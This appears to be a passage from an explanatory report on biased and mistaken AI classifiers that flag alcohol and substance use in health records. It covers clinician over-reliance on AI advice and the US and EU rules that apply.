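The nearest equivalent for alcohol is *Unhealthy alcohol use detection in electronic health records* (Ju, Solka and colleagues, 2025), which searched the primary care records of 133,144 patients at a large health system in the American Midwest. Diagnosis codes and screening scores identified 820 people with unhealthy alcohol use, while a text-reading tool identified 48,262, or 36% of patients. The same tool had flagged 15% of patients in the earlier study of people awaiting surgery, according to Newswise.

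The researchers recruited 85 patients from each group and asked about their drinking. Of the patients the tool had flagged, 20% reported alcohol use disorder, another 27% reported risky drinking, and 53% reported neither.

If the 85 are typical, the tool correctly flagged about 22,700 patients and wrongly flagged about 25,500. Because the sample is small, the number of wrong flags could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 31,000. The true number may also be lower if some people understated their drinking. Despite these errors, the tool appears to have found far more risky drinkers than the codes and scores did.

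About 30% of the patients with a code or a positive score also reported neither problem. Some may have cut down since the entry was made, and so may some patients the tool flagged from old notes.

The study didn't measure the effect on care, because the patients' doctors didn't receive the flags. It also can't show how many drinkers the tool misses, because the researchers didn't question patients whom neither method had identified. Its published summary gives no results by race, employment or housing. The University of Michigan says in *Could AI help primary care clinics spot risky drinking habits?* that clinicians would still need to do their own screening, since AI makes errors and people's drinking changes.

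One AI tool for alcohol, the commercial system Previct Alcohol, is in regular use, but it doesn't read clinical notes. It predicts relapses in people already in treatment, partly from breathalyser readings. Frimpong and Hlormenu report that longer relapses were 18% less likely when the system notified caregivers of a predicted relapse, though there was no control group. They found no assessment of the system's fairness.

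### What a missed case costs

A patient missed by a model is worse off only if a flag would have led to help. *Information standards for recording alcohol use in electronic health records* cites a meta-analysis in which general practitioners recognised only 42% of alcohol use disorders and correctly recorded only 27%. A model that misses some patients could therefore still improve on current practice, as long as doctors don't treat the absence of a flag as a reason not to ask about drinking.

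Fewer than a quarter of hospital patients with a recognised substance problem receive evidence-based treatment before they leave, according to Frimpong and Hlormenu. For every 100 patients with opioid misuse in each group, the older opioid classifier missed 15 more Black patients than White patients. If a quarter of recognised patients received treatment and nobody else noticed the missed ones, those 15 extra misses would leave about 4 more Black patients per 100 without treatment. This would seriously harm those 4 patients, but the treatment gap would be much smaller than the gap in error rates.

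The gap would matter more if the hospital treated more of the patients it recognised. At a treatment rate of 80%, the same 15 misses would leave 12 people without treatment they would otherwise have received. A hospital that improves its addiction care therefore has more reason to check its screening tool for bias.

Patient Care Online's *routine alcohol screening scores linked to mortality risk in primary care patients* reports that patients aged 18 to 29 with very high-risk drinking had about three times the death rate of low-risk drinkers, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6 times. The alcohol classifier that Borgese and colleagues audited underestimated risk in patients aged 18 to 44, which includes this group. But the threefold difference is the risk associated with heavy drinking, and treatment would remove only part of it, so we can't use it to work out how many deaths result from missed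 cases.

### What a false label costs

When a model wrongly records alcohol use disorder, the error can last longer than when it misses a heavy drinker. A nurse may find the missed case by asking about alcohol at the next visit, but a doctor who sees the disorder already recorded may see no reason to ask.

The evidence that a false alcohol or drug label changes treatment is indirect. Judgmental wording led junior doctors and language models to choose less intensive treatment, but those experiments used invented patients and didn't test the effect of a mistaken diagnosis. Nobody seems to have counted how often a false label leads to weaker pain relief, a refused transplant assessment or a child-protection inquiry.

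Frimpong and Hlormenu say that people underreport substance use because they fear judgment, legal trouble, or losing their job or custody of their children. They cite a 2025 survey of 357 patients in which those who felt more stigma were less willing to share addiction records beyond the place that treated them. These findings show that patients worry about labels, but not how often people lose jobs or custody because of one.

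Patients' fear of being falsely labelled could cause harm even if the consequences of a label are rare. A patient who discovers a false label may say less about alcohol at the next appointment, which would make the notes vaguer and could lead a model to rely more on social details. No study has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to store a model's flag as a temporary prompt to ask about drinking. Staff could then delete the flag if the patient's AUDIT score is low, to keep it out of the medical history.

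### Do clinicians correct biased advice?

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and the clinicians had to choose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the man's race and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

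Without AI advice, the clinicians showed no significant bias. The researchers then gave some of them recommendations from a model deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. These clinicians had 54% higher odds of calling the police for a Black man than for a White man, and 49% higher odds if the man was Muslim. For example, if they called the police for 30% of White men, they would call them for about 40% of Black men.

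The wording of the advice made a large difference. Some clinicians saw a recommendation to call the police, while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The table shows how much each multiplied the odds that a clinician called the police.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Unbiased model | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Clinicians who saw the biased model's flags did not follow them, and their decisions showed no significant bias. But the plausible ranges for the effect of race overlap in the two conditions, so some bias may have remained. Clinicians were also less influenced by the unbiased model when it showed flags. A hospital that shows "possible heavy drinking" instead of "refer to addiction services" may therefore protect some patients from a biased model but lose some of the benefit of an unbiased one.

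The Wisconsin alert did make a recommendation, but doctors dismissed it most of the time. Participants in an experiment see only a handful of cases and may assume the advice deserves attention. A doctor who has closed the same alert repeatedly probably doesn't assume that, so experiments like this one may overstate how much advice influences busy clinicians.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with the help of an AI model; 226 saw explanations of its predictions and 231 did not, as The Hospitalist reports. A biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. According to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations didn't help, even though they showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density. So a doctor might accept a high alcohol-risk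 rating even if an explanation showed that it was based on the patient's layoff.

Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if they saw no supporting citation, but only 35% if they judged that a cited source supported it. The researchers did not randomly assign which answers had supporting citations, so the wrong answers that had them may have been more convincing for other reasons. The result is still a reason for caution with any system that quotes the patient's note. A doctor who sees "social drinker" quoted next to a high-risk rating may trust the rating more, although the quote hardly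 supports it.

Estimates of how often clinicians accept wrong advice vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led the radiologists to trust the system too much.

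In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, wrong advice caused otherwise unlikely errors in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made the pathologists rely more on the advice. The 7% doesn't contradict the radiology figures, because the two studies measured different things. Neither study involved a judgment like whether a social drinker has a problem, where a doctor has less to check the advice against.

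Two other studies are more encouraging but don't test biased advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. Advice from GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores by 18 percentage points in both groups. But the advice was the same for both patients, so it contained no bias for the physicians to correct.

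The other, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is a trial in real care. A classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But if the chatbot's conclusions usually matched the doctors' own, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had copied it. A better test would look only at cases where the chatbot was wrong.

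None of these experiments varied the patient's job or housing as described in the note. Researchers could test this by giving one group of doctors the invented man's note with a high-risk flag triggered by the layoff, and another group the same note without the flag. The flag would have done little harm if it only led doctors to ask more often how much he drinks. But if doctors who saw the flag more often wrote "alcohol use disorder" in his chart without asking, the model's bias would have affected his diagnosis.

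### Legal duties

US non-discrimination law covers only some of the details in a social history. A 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models. Since May 2025, it has also required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Employment and housing are not on this list, so using a model that classifies patients differently because of a layoff would break the rule only if this amounted to discrimination on one of the listed grounds.

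From January 2025, another US rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they had assessed those tools for fairness. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital should check whether it still applies before relying on it.

Addiction records have extra confidentiality protection under 42 CFR Part 2, which is meant to make patients less afraid to seek treatment. Frimpong and Hlormenu explain that the government revised these rules in 2024 and began enforcing the new version in 2026. The rules cover records from addiction treatment programs, so they often will not apply to a flag that a model generates on a general ward.

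The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and allow for human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An alcohol classifier could fall under either date, depending on what the hospital uses it for and whether it counts as a medical device.
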